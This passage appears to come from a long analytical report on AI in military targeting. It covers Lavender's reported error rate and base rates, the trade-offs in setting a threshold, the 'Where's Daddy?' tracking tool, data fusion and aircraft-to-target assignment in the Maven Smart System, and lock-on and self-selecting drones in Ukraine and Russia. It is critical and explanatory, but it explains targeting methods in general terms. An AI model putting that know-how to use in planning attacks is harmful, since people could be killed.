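| Not flagged | 3,000 | 960,300 | 963,300 |
| Total | 30,000 | 970,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 36,700 people flagged, 9,700 are not members, so 26% of the names are wrong. The model makes a mistake about only one non-member in a hundred, but there are 970,000 of them. (The total happens to be close to the number Lavender reportedly flagged, which is no evidence that Lavender performed like this.)

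The share of wrong names depends heavily on how rare the members are. If the same model searched the same million people for a group with 3,000 members, it would flag 2,700 of them along with 9,970 non-members, and 79% of the names would be wrong. An error rate measured on one search therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

### What the reported "10% error" could mean

Four of Abraham's sources said Lavender marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, most of them junior. B. said this was the peak and the number kept changing with the threshold. The IDF denies that such a kill list exists.

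The sources also said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that the system was right about 90% of them. The army then approved its wide use. Since the sample contained only flagged people, the 10% error rate probably means that about 10% of the names on the list were wrong, which would be some 3,700 people out of 37,000.

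This would be an impressive result for a classifier. To match it, the model in the invented example would have to wrongly flag about 0.3% of non-members instead of 1%.

Other readings of the figure don't work. If Lavender had flagged 10% of all non-members, it would have flagged 97,000 of them in the invented example, and far more in a population the size of Gaza's. The figure also can't sensibly mean that 10% of all its classifications were wrong, because a program that flagged nobody would do better, with errors only on the 30,000 members, or 3% of people. And the sample can't show whether Lavender missed 10% of the real members, because it included only people Lavender had flagged.

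Even on the natural reading, the error rate is uncertain. A sample of 300 with 10% errors is compatible with a true rate of roughly 7% to 13%. A bigger problem is that Abraham's article describes two different standards for a correct result. It says in one place that the check concerned "affiliation with Hamas", and in another that the wrong 10% were not members of Hamas's military wing. The IDF's own procedures allow attacks on members of an organised armed group and on people who directly participate in hostilities, and a police officer could be affiliated with Hamas without falling into either category. If the checkers accepted affiliation, they would have counted some unlawful targets as correct.

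The sample may also have missed errors that arose later. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when an operative had given his phone to a son, an older brother or someone else. Checking that a listed name belongs to a militant doesn't show who is carrying his phone on the night of the strike.

### Where to set the threshold

Someone has to decide what score is high enough to make a person a target. B. said this threshold changed with demand, and on days when too few people met it, "we attacked at a lower threshold".

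A simple rule shows what such a choice involves. Let *p* be the chance that a person is a member, *C1* the cost of flagging someone who isn't, and *C2* the cost of missing someone who is. Flagging the person is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C1*. Leaving the person alone is a mistake with probability *p*, and its expected cost is *p* × *C2*. Flagging has the lower expected cost when

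(1 − *p*) × *C1* < *p* × *C2*

and rearranging this gives the rule:

flag if *p* > *C1* / (*C1* + *C2*)

The threshold is 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally bad, 0.9 if a false flag is nine times as bad as a miss, and 0.99 if it is 99 times as bad. Data can help to estimate *p* but cannot supply *C1* and *C2*. Their ratio represents how bad it is to treat a civilian as a fighter compared with letting a fighter go, and a person makes that value judgement even if nobody writes it down. If an officer lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 on a slow day, when nothing about the people on the list has changed, the officer is acting as if a false flag had gone from being as bad as nine misses to being as bad as four.

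Lowering the threshold can also do more damage than is apparent from the overall error rate. Suppose that in the invented example a lower threshold finds 95% of members instead of 90%, but wrongly flags 2% of everyone else instead of 1%. The list gains 1,500 members and 9,700 other people, so 87% of the added names are wrong. B. recalled a similar problem when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, saying the machine started to bring up civil defence personnel and police officers.

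The rule also makes it look odd that junior militants reportedly got the least checking. Several of Abraham's sources thought these militants hardly mattered, and one called them "garbage targets". If missing such a person does little harm, then *C2* is small and the threshold should be higher than for a commander. One source defended the lighter checking by saying that officers' time was too scarce to spend on junior targets. Officers' time does matter, and the rule leaves it out, but including it means weighing it against the risk of killing a civilian, which is also a value judgement.

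The right threshold depends on what happens after a person is flagged. If the flag only sends a name to an analyst who investigates properly, as the IDF says, then a mistaken flag wastes a few hours of work and a low threshold is sensible. If the flag leads almost directly to a bombing, as Abraham's sources say it did in the early weeks, a mistake may lead to someone's death and the same threshold would be reckless. The dispute over whether Lavender was an aid or a kill list is therefore also a dispute about *C1*.

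Some people will object to assigning numerical weights to these mistakes at all. Human Rights Watch points out that the laws of war presume a person is a civilian, so a commander isn't free to trade false flags against misses at whatever rate seems useful. The rule can approximate that presumption only if *C1* is very large. The rule also leaves out the relatives and neighbours who may die with a man the model has correctly identified. Armed forces handle those deaths through separate limits.

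### "Where's Daddy?"

Once a person is on a list, officers have to find him. According to Abraham, several programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", tracked thousands of people at once and alerted an officer when one of them arrived home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, but not the details of how it works.

The core of such a tool may not need machine learning. Kingsley describes a common method in which software compared a phone's location with its owner's home address. When the two roughly matched, the software flagged and recorded the owner's calls, and Arabic-speaking soldiers listened to work out whether they had found the wanted man. According to The Washington Post, some units also used facial recognition to compare real-time photos of people in their homes with pictures in the Lavender database.

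Each step can add errors. A position estimated from cell towers can put a phone in the neighbouring district. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 90% chance each that the name is right, that the phone is with its owner and that the location is right. If these errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is only 73%. The information also goes out of date. In November 2023 an Israeli strike aimed at a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad killed two women but not him, because he had left. An official told The New York Times that officers had last checked his whereabouts seven hours earlier.

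"Where's Daddy?", as Abraham's sources describe it, compares locations and sends an alert when a targeted man comes home. Of the three tools, it sounds the most like one that hunts people. One source, an intelligence officer, said that "the system is built to look for them" at home, because bombing a family's house was easier than striking a man elsewhere. But if the man stays away, the program doesn't try to draw him back or suggest another place to attack him. Officers could use the same alert to hold fire until he had left his family, and by the sources' account it was officers who chose to strike when he came in.

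## Combining data and matching weapons to targets: the Maven Smart System

Maven's detectors produce boxes on a screen, Lavender produces names and the Gospel produces addresses. Before an attack, people still have to compare that output with other intelligence, find an aircraft or gun that can reach the target, get permission and send the order. US staff used to do this on many separate systems, but now do much of it on Palantir's Maven Smart System.

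Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) sums up the Maven Smart System in three functions: it generates targets, matches munitions to them and assesses the damage. These functions cover nearly the whole kill chain, so if a targeting system as a whole can have a combat goal, Maven is a likely candidate.

### From many feeds to one map

At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, the platform drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Manson. People in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The sources include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Many come from equipment with its own data format, and before the platform existed, analysts sometimes had to work from paper printouts collected from different terminals. Cukor recalled in 2026 that his people spent about 97% of their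 time gathering data and 3% analysing it, though those figures sound more like an impression than a measurement.

The software first converts the feeds to common coordinates, times and units, which takes only ordinary programming. It then fuses the data by determining whether two reports describe the same object and, if so, combining them.

A textbook method for combining reports gives more weight to the more precise one. Suppose a drone camera places the truck from the earlier example 40 metres past a bridge, with a typical error of 10 metres. A radar places it 70 metres past the bridge, with a typical error of 20 metres. The weights depend on the square of the error, so the camera's report counts four times as much as the radar's:

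(4 × 40 + 1 × 70) / 5 = 46 metres

If the two errors are independent, the combined position has a typical error of about 9 metres, smaller than either sensor's alone.

But if there were two trucks, the method has merged them into one, placed it somewhere between them and given the result a smaller margin of error. It can also make the opposite mistake and show one truck as two. Reports may also share an origin, as when one agency copies an old entry from another's database, and the map may then seem to show two sources agreeing when there is only one. Palantir's methods may be more elaborate than this, but any data fusion can go wrong in these ways.

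In her interview with Bateman, Manson says Cukor wanted the map to show a white dot that a user could click to get a coordinate for an attack. Such a dot is easy to use partly because it doesn't show how it was produced. Unless the display marks the difference, a dot based on a ten-year-old record can look as reliable as one based on live video. The platform also limits what people see according to their role and clearance, as Probasco notes, so two users looking at the same dot may have different evidence for it.

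### From a click to a strike

At a Palantir conference in March 2026, Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, demonstrated how the software can be used after a detector has drawn a box around an object such as the truck. With a few clicks, the user moves the detection into a workflow, a series of screens that takes it from one task to the next. The software proposes courses of action and compares nearby aircraft and other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the effects through the sensor feeds. Stanley said staff had previously needed eight or nine systems for this.

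The demonstration makes the process look more automatic than it probably is. A former senior defence official, quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), called the video an "extended Palantir commercial" and said viewers had wrongly concluded that AI was running the war. Defense One, drawing on the journalist Shashank Joshi, describes a longer process in which intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, a specialist called a weaponeer matches them with munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander before other staff write the orders. Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target.

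The steps in the demonstration use different kinds of software. The entries below for merging and ranking are inferences, because public accounts describe what these parts produce but not how they calculate it.

| Step | Kind of software | What it optimises while in use |
|---|---|---|
| Converting and displaying feeds | Ordinary programming | Nothing |
| Detecting objects | Learned model | Nothing (training ended earlier) |
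| Merging reports | Statistical estimation, perhaps with learned parts | The fit between reports |
| Passing a chosen detection on for approval | Workflow software | Nothing |
| Ranking aircraft or weapons | Optimisation or a scoring rule, perhaps with learned parts | Time, distance, fuel and similar costs |
| Sending the order | Workflow software | Nothing |
| Checking effects | Workflow software, with learned models to help read images | Nothing |

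Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* calls the ranking tool the "AI Asset Tasking Recommender". Despite its name, the tool may not use machine learning, since a program can compare flight times and fuel without it. Language models were added later and, according to Defense One, mainly help users operate the system's other parts.

### Matching weapons to targets

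Choosing an aircraft for a single target is simple, because staff can list the options and take the best one. It is harder when they must allocate a limited number of aircraft among several targets. Mathematicians call this the assignment problem. Each possible pairing of aircraft and target has a cost, and the goal is to find the set of pairings with the lowest total.

Let *c*(*i*, *j*) be the cost of sending aircraft *i* to target *j*, and let *x*(*i*, *j*) be 1 if the plan includes that pairing and 0 if it doesn't. The problem is then to

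minimise the sum of *c*(*i*, *j*) × *x*(*i*, *j*) over all pairs

on condition that every target gets one aircraft and no aircraft gets more than one target.

In an invented example, the cost is the number of minutes an aircraft needs to reach a target.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft A | 5 | 6 |
| Aircraft B | 7 | 20 |

The fastest pairing is aircraft A with target 1, at 5 minutes. Choosing it first leaves aircraft B with target 2, at 20 minutes, for a total of 25. Sending A to target 2 and B to target 1 takes a total of 6 + 7 = 13 minutes. A's flight is one minute longer, but B's is 13 minutes shorter.

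Aircraft A is the fastest option for both targets, so it would top the ranked list for each. Staff who took the targets in order and accepted the top suggestion each time would get the worse plan. CSIS describes the platform as ranking candidates for a given strike, which leaves open whether it also plans many strikes together.

There are about 2.4 billion billion ways to assign 20 aircraft to 20 targets, with one aircraft per target. A computer can find the best plan without trying them all, using an efficient method that the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1955. The method needs no training data. In real planning, some targets need several weapons and some aircraft can attack several targets, but planners can still handle many of the complications with ordinary optimisation. For example, they can rule out sending an aircraft to a target it lacks the fuel to reach by giving that pairing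 a very large penalty.

The result also depends on what people choose to minimise. Suppose target 1 is a rocket launcher that may be about to fire, so a planner counts each minute of delay in reaching it as ten. The first plan's weighted total is then 5 × 10 + 20 = 70 and the second's is 6 + 7 × 10 = 76, so the first plan is now better, even though the flight times haven't changed.

The requirement that every target get an aircraft matters even more. Without it, the program would minimise total flight time by sending no aircraft, for a total of zero. In this example, then, the program plans strikes only because somebody wrote that requirement. Designers could instead give the program a reward for each target hit, but they would still have to choose that reward.

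The sum also has no term for whether a target is lawful, or still military. If target 2 has become a clinic since someone put it on the target list, the best plan still totals 13 and still sends aircraft A there. A programmer could block strikes on every place on the no-strike list, but this helps only if that list is right. On the first day of the war with Iran, US forces hit a building in Minab. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports a preliminary US assessment that intelligence maps had failed to show that the building had become a school. People therefore have to establish each target's status before they enter the target, and check it again before the strike.

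This kind of software comes closer to having a goal than the detectors do, because it minimises something while in use and calculates a new plan if aircraft B has to turn back. A satnav similarly recalculates the route when a driver misses a turn. But the ranking software does nothing to get a strike approved after an officer refuses, just as a satnav does nothing to get the car to its destination after the driver parks and goes home. The software finds quick ways to reach the targets on a list that people supplied. The comparison with a satnav is weaker when the output goes straight to a weapon.

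### How much can run after approval

Rozouvan's *Special Report*, an article for the defence publisher Janes, draws on conversations with Palantir representatives in May 2026. It reports that parts of the software behind the Maven Smart System can be automated to the point where a person approves a target and the system makes the remaining connections between the sensor and the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on using a phone or tablet. In another example, the platform sent a message over Link 16, a military data network, to an aircraft's fire-control computer. The pilot then only had to confirm the attack by releasing the missile.

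Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's defence work in the UK, told Janes that a human remains in the loop but that the software can adapt to how far a military wants to automate targeting, within legal bounds. Palantir has an interest in making its product sound capable and controllable, and these examples don't show how often any armed force works this way in combat. Rozouvan adds that some European militaries are further along than others in connecting sensors to weapons automatically.

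Automating the steps after approval can change what the approval covers. In the Air Force's doctrine, staff estimate the harm to bystanders before an authorised person decides. If software chooses the weapon afterwards, the person who approved an attack on the truck may not know how large the explosion near the farmhouse will be. Designers could address this by limiting each approval to certain weapons, or by sending the final pairing of weapon and target back for a second decision. The pilot is a further check, but has little basis for questioning the target if given little more than a coordinate.

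Even in the most automated of these examples, a person picks the target. The software carries out that choice, though perhaps too quickly for anyone to reconsider.

### What the speed figures count

In a 2024 study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Probasco reported that a targeting cell of about 20 people using the platform matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Probasco's team interviewed people involved in the project and watched a development exercise in June 2023. The corps achieved this result in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that build up from simulations to live fire at practice targets. The comparison leaves out the staff of at least 21 companies that helped develop the software, and it includes no error rate. Practice targets are also easier to target than an enemy who hides among civilians.

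People chose what the platform would get better at. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps and later Central Command, judged the project by how efficient targeting became rather than by whether developers met software milestones.

Probasco also wrote that army leaders hoped firing units could one day make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target. Sandboxx describes the platform as already able to nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour. If the two figures have the same origin, Sandboxx's description mistakes a hope for an existing capability and counts dismissed targets as nominations.

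US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. CSIS writes that Maven helped and calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before. But the count includes every target struck, whatever the software contributed. Staff had probably selected many of the first day's targets long before the war. Others, according to Manson, may have been moving or newly found. The software's speed would matter most for those, but the total doesn't show how many there were.

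By 8 April 2026 the White House had counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Stanley later credited Maven with helping to strike them. According to Manson's figures, cited by GZERO Media (2026), the platform could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 with them. At 5,000 a day, US forces would have got through all 13,000 in less than three days. Something other than the software must have set the pace, perhaps the supply of aircraft and munitions or the number of places worth hitting. Stanley asked whether supply chains could support that kind of fighting for months or years.

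These totals also don't measure whether the strikes hit the right targets or helped win the war. According to Klare, the White House said all the targets were legitimate, while news organisations reported the destruction of civilian facilities. Manson warned that a military can hit many targets quickly and still misjudge something as basic as the enemy's will to fight.

The number of users has also grown fast. CSIS cites a report of more than 20,000 in May 2025 and a claim by Palantir that the number had doubled every six months for over two years. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that the number had risen from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000. Doubling every six months from 20,000 would give about 50,000 by January and 127,000 by September, so Mazol's figures fit Palantir's claim fairly well.

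Most of these people may have little to do with choosing targets. The users include Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies, and the National Guard Bureau, where staff learned to use the platform for information ranging from weather to troop locations. Stanley's office said Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" data systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). A user count doesn't measure skill either. In early 2026 the U.S. Army was still developing a standard eight-hour course for operators, and the head of its training plan said the platform was spreading so fast that training had to catch up.

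### A permanent programme, and buyers abroad

In May 2024, the Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir for the Maven Smart System, worth up to $480 million. A year later, it raised the maximum to nearly $1.3 billion. Both figures are spending limits, so they don't show how much Palantir has received.

On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a "program of record" by the end of September. This status brings a dedicated line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). The memo also promises rigorous testing and clear lines of accountability, according to Manson (2026), in *Pentagon to push AI battlefield integration with focus on Maven*. Those promises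 matter because the platform had already spread to every regional command without this status. Probasco told DefenseScoop that it had grown so quickly because it had very little structure, and wondered whether the new status would squash the innovation that made it popular.

A former senior defence official raised a more basic concern in the same article, saying that a platform for sharing information and one for commanding forces are "two fundamentally different things". The official said that Maven, as a program of record, could in theory begin to carry out targeting itself, whereas before it had generated targets for people to review. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether this is happening. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reports that the Pentagon requested more than $1.5 billion for fiscal year 2027 to expand access to the platform,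 but had disclosed very little about its recent progress in linking up the commands.

The expansion continued on 1 October 2026, when broader licensing for the US Marine Corps took effect, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). At the end of November, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reported that Poland had also signed a contract for the platform. *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the contract's value at $300 million.

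NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), published by the alliance's technology agency, NCIA, lists intelligence fusion, targeting and planning among the system's uses and says that the purchase took only six months. Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* reports that NATO didn't hold a competition, which may be one reason for the speed. After the platform was running at two NATO headquarters, Vice Admiral Morley told Janes that the alliance was still "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

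## Ukraine's battlefield software and self-steering drones

Ukraine has built its own shared map and put targeting software inside its weapons. Its army has fewer soldiers than Russia's, and Russian jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study drawing on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, found broad agreement that machines should replace people in direct combat, though nobody had yet written this aim into a formal strategy.

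### Delta, the shared map

Delta collects reports from drones, satellites, fixed cameras and scouts, and shows enemy positions on a digital map. These sources supply tens of terabytes of data a day, according to CSIS, and almost every unit commander can open the map on a phone or tablet. Drone crews use Mission Control, a Delta application, to plan flights and avoid hitting their own side (Institute for the Study of War, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, 2025). *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) describes how volunteers' applications grew into a loose network of programs that can keep working when some parts fail.

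Some of these programs turn sound and speech into entries on the map. Zvook uses a network of microphones to listen for drones and missiles, and its detections typically appear in Delta within 12 seconds. CSIS gives its false positive rate as 1.6%. As with Lavender's reported 10% error, the meaning of this figure depends on what it is a percentage of, which for Zvook could be all alerts or all harmless sounds. Another program, Griselda, extracts names and places from intercepted Russian calls and from soldiers' chat messages. Its founder estimates that it cuts human labour by 99%. Crews can then send a drone to the mapped location to check whether anything is there.

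Ukraine's newest battlefield software is for headquarters. Its A1 AI Center is testing SPECTR, which analyses battlefield data, automates staff work and predicts Russian manoeuvres, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s New SPECTR AI Platform Aims to Outsmart Russian Forces*.

### Software that watches drone video

Volunteers began building Ukraine's video detectors in 2022, when Russian columns were moving along Ukrainian roads. The team, which became the Avengers group within the defence ministry's Delta project, labelled footage from roadside cameras and trained models to recognise Russian equipment. The roadside models became much less useful after Russian forces withdrew from the north, so the team had to switch to drone video, in which the same tank could appear from many angles and at many sizes. Maven's detectors had similar trouble when they were used outside the desert.

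Avengers responded by setting common rules for labelling and building one large collection of labelled images. A drone maker can ask for the part that matches its product, such as footage from a certain camera or altitude, and train a model on it without taking sensitive data away. The team also keeps a separate test collection that includes tanks in unusual colours, in bushes and under nets. According to CSIS, small models for particular kinds of footage were much more accurate in practice than a single model for all footage.

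These models work with VEZHA, Delta's system for streaming live drone video. VEZHA ranks the streams by how much is happening in them, so analysts look at fighting or moving vehicles before empty fields. In early 2025, people still did most of the work of identifying objects and logging events. Computing power was limited, so the team ran detection on recorded video only for the hardest cases, such as blurred footage from high altitude. Kostiuk and colleagues cite an October 2025 news report that gives the software's detection time as two seconds, but this figure doesn't measure how often its detections are correct.

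The detectors have the same kind of training objective as Maven's, but the ranking affects people's choices differently. The detectors may miss a well-hidden gun in a field, and fewer analysts will then watch that field. Developers chose the ranking rule, but analysts who rarely open the low-ranked streams may not notice what they are missing.

### Two million hours of footage

Ukraine collected about two million hours of drone video in 2024, or about 228 years' worth. *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026) takes the figure from a Forces News interview with the drone analyst David Hambling. Britain is helping to fund an AI centre in Ukraine's defence ministry, and Ukraine is offering to share its footage in return.

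Much of this footage needs work before a model can learn from it. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, which draws on more than a dozen interviews, reports that the footage is often inconsistent in quality and that finding, sorting and labelling the useful parts is among the most expensive steps in development. Hits may also be overrepresented, since a government scheme rewards units with points for confirmed strikes, which gives them more reason to keep video of hits than of misses.

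Some companies train on public data instead. ZIR, a Ukrainian firm, used it to build software that recognises tanks, artillery and infantry, but also civilian cars and minivans.

### How a drone stays on its target

Most of Ukraine's small attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. The radio link often fails in the last few hundred metres, because of jamming near the target or because the drone drops behind a hill or building. Terminal guidance lets the drone steer itself over this last stretch.

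The pilot finds a target in the video and switches on the lock. Software then searches for the target in each new frame, and a controller steers the drone to reduce the gap between the target's position in the image and the aim point. This is called feedback control. A device repeatedly measures how far something is from a chosen value, called the set point, and acts to reduce the difference. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room in the same way.

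A motorised camera that films a lecturer works in much the same way. If the lecturer appears 80 pixels to the right of the centre and each correction removes a quarter of the gap, the gap shrinks to 60 pixels, then 45, then about 34. When the lecturer walks to the left, the camera turns left without anyone planning that movement in advance. The American company Skydio first developed its tracking software for consumer drones that followed athletes, and later adapted it for the reconnaissance drones that it sends to Ukraine.

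Some lock-on systems use very little AI. Kostiuk and colleagues explain that basic ones follow visual contrast and need no training, while advanced ones use trained models that can distinguish types of objects and hold the lock when something partly hides the target. A contrast tracker would follow a bus or a haystack the same way it follows a tank. VGI-9, which manufacturers described to CSIS as one of the most widely used systems, relies mainly on fixed computer-vision algorithms in the final phase. The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian company, sells a module for about $50 to $100 that adds a neural network to refine the target's outline.

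The Bumblebee, one of the more advanced drones, comes from a company founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) notes that the company, once called Swift Beat, is now Perennial Autonomy. A copy of an eyewitness report, *Ukranian Drones*, describes two pilots who compared the Bumblebee's video with a digital map, agreed that they had found the right building, and then flipped a switch. The drone lost its connection on the way down but kept adjusting its heading and speed, and it exploded against an outside wall. Human-controlled drones had missed the same building. The reporter couldn't tell whether the explosion had hurt anyone inside.

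### What the controller can and cannot revise

Each correction the controller makes changes the drone's position and therefore the next image from its camera, whereas a detector's output does not affect the next image it receives. If the wind pushes the drone sideways or the truck turns, the controller steers the drone to the truck by a different path. This makes the controller a better candidate for pursuing a goal than any classifier.

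VGI-9 can change the drone's heading, speed and path. According to CSIS, it can follow vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. While the radio link lasts, the pilot can also nudge the drone towards a weaker part of a tank.

A simple lock-on controller can't revise the choice of target. If the soldiers in a truck raise their hands, or the truck turns out to be an ambulance, its position in the image is the same, so the controller makes the same steering corrections. It also can't postpone the attack, switch to a more important vehicle or prompt the pilot to look again. It doesn't measure whether the truck is military or whether destroying it would help anyone. Once the link is lost, the pilot can't correct the drone's course or call off the attack either.

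The controller reduces a distance in an image rather than pursuing the truck itself. The drone reaches the truck only if the tracking software is right about where the truck is. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last minute and struck a pile of debris. The tracking software may have confused the two. If so, the controller worked correctly, although the drone's crew would have counted the attack as a failure. Whether such narrow pursuit amounts to a goal depends on how much a system must be able to revise to count as having one.

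### Three degrees of drone autonomy

Ukrainian sources often use "autonomous" for any vehicle without a crew. In 2026 President Zelenskyy announced that ground robots and drones had captured a Russian position without infantry, but The Decoder (2026) cautions that "unmanned" doesn't mean "autonomous". People remotely steered the machines used in a similar attack near Kharkiv in December 2024. The label is less useful than knowing what people choose before an attack and what they leave to the software.

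| Degree | What people choose | What the software chooses | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a chosen target | The individual target | The path to it | Fielded by both sides |
| Choosing within limits | An area and a class of object | Which object to attack | In use on some Ukrainian drones, by official and expert accounts; both sides are also running tests |
| Searching freely | When and where to launch | What to attack, with no further human decision | One claimed Ukrainian test; claims about Russian drones |

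The evidence is strongest for following a chosen target, and comes from manufacturers, soldiers, combat video and outside analysts in both years. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times, describes target-following as the only kind of machine vision that either side had used at scale in attacks.

The drones that can choose targets within limits have mainly been "middle strike" drones, which attack supply routes and depots up to about 200 kilometres behind the front. Ukraine's defence ministry described them in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. An operator flies the drone to a designated area, where the software takes over. It tracks the drone's position by comparing the ground with stored satellite images and searches for military equipment. When it recognises some, it marks the target and steers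 the drone into a dive.

The ministry's account doesn't mention a person confirming the marked target. In Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says the Hornet, a drone from Schmidt's company, can "independently select its target" once it is over Russian-held territory. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that soldiers from Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said the Bumblebee can pick out a particular target from a set and work with or without a pilot.

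But former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said Ukraine was still testing, in Russian-occupied Crimea, systems that choose targets independently. The accounts may be compatible if a pilot usually watches the video and can stop an attack while the drone is still connected. It seems safe to say that Ukraine has fielded software that can choose among objects, but it is much less clear how often the software does so without a person's agreement.

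The best-documented fatal case is Russian. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators found that drones from the attack had cameras and small computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. They concluded that people had chosen the petrol station and that the drone was supposed to choose a target there, probably propane tanks. It failed to get around a nearby building and never reached the tanks, according to The Insider.

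Several headlines, including Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), called this drone fully autonomous. No person controlled its final attack, but people had already chosen the place and the kind of object to attack, so it belongs in the table's middle row. The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. But they showed reporters wreckage from two similar drones, and the examiners said they could tell from the code which kinds of target the software had learned to recognise.

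The main claim of free search comes from one man, the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy. He said in June 2026 that ten quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut about two years earlier with orders to destroy everything they encountered. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that the drones killed two Russian soldiers and that this was a one-off test. Kyiv hasn't confirmed the claim. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes any such attack hard to check. Ukraine's rules forbid fully autonomous targeting in the final stage, though Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports talks about loosening them.

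The line between choosing a target within limits and searching freely isn't sharp. An instruction to hit "a fuel truck on this road tonight" leaves the software little choice, but "any vehicle within 100 kilometres" leaves it a great deal, even though a person has still named a class and an area.

### Russian counterparts and groups of drones

Russia has followed a similar path. It introduced machine vision on the Lancet-3 in 2023, and in May 2025 it announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light drone that homes in on a target chosen by its operator. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* (2026) lists later models, including the V2U, which reportedly selects its own targets, and the Geran-4, which Russia unveiled in 2026. The AI version of the Molniya handles navigation, search and the final attack on board, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's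 AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026). Ukrainian forces have shot one down over Zaporizhzhia.

Both sides are also trying to get drones to work together. The Ukrainian company Swarmer makes software that turns an objective into actions for several drones. The software learned from data on more than 82,000 combat missions to approximate what experienced pilots do. Such software can adjust more than a lock-on controller can, including the drones' routes, roles and timing, but people still set the objective. Kostiuk and colleagues found that units usually flew three to eight drones with Swarmer's software, and that soldiers remained cautious because communications are unreliable and conditions change quickly.

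### From "raw" technology to wide use

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither side had used AI drones at scale. One Ukrainian manufacturer, after almost two years of testing, called the technology "raw". FPV cameras couldn't recognise targets 500 metres away, and the drones had trouble homing in on moving targets. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it made that year.

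A year later, Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, wrote that FPV drones began getting AI targeting on a large scale in 2025 and that middle-strike drones followed in spring 2026. Trench Art's *The Tech Took Years To Get Here* (2026) reported that one Ukrainian corps was flying so many Hornet drones that they sometimes crossed paths while hunting supply trucks up to 100 miles from the front.

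The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The institute didn't count lock-on systems as fully AI-enabled, because a person still had to identify the target. The manufacturer who called the technology raw also said that terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones flying longer distances, and the Hornet is a drone of that kind. Readers of the sceptical report might therefore have expected the Hornet to succeed once makers could produce enough of them, as it did in 2026.

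Videos support at least the claim that the Hornet has a long range. France 24 examined 13 videos of Hornet strikes and found that nine of the strikes were more than 80 kilometres behind the front. But military units choose which videos to post, so the sample can't show how many Hornets missed or never arrived.

The share of drones with any such guidance is still unknown. Axe says that Ukraine makes millions of FPV drones and tens of thousands of middle-strike drones a year, but not how many carry the software. Fedorov says that drones account for over 95% of strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*), but that figure includes drones that people steer all the way to the target.

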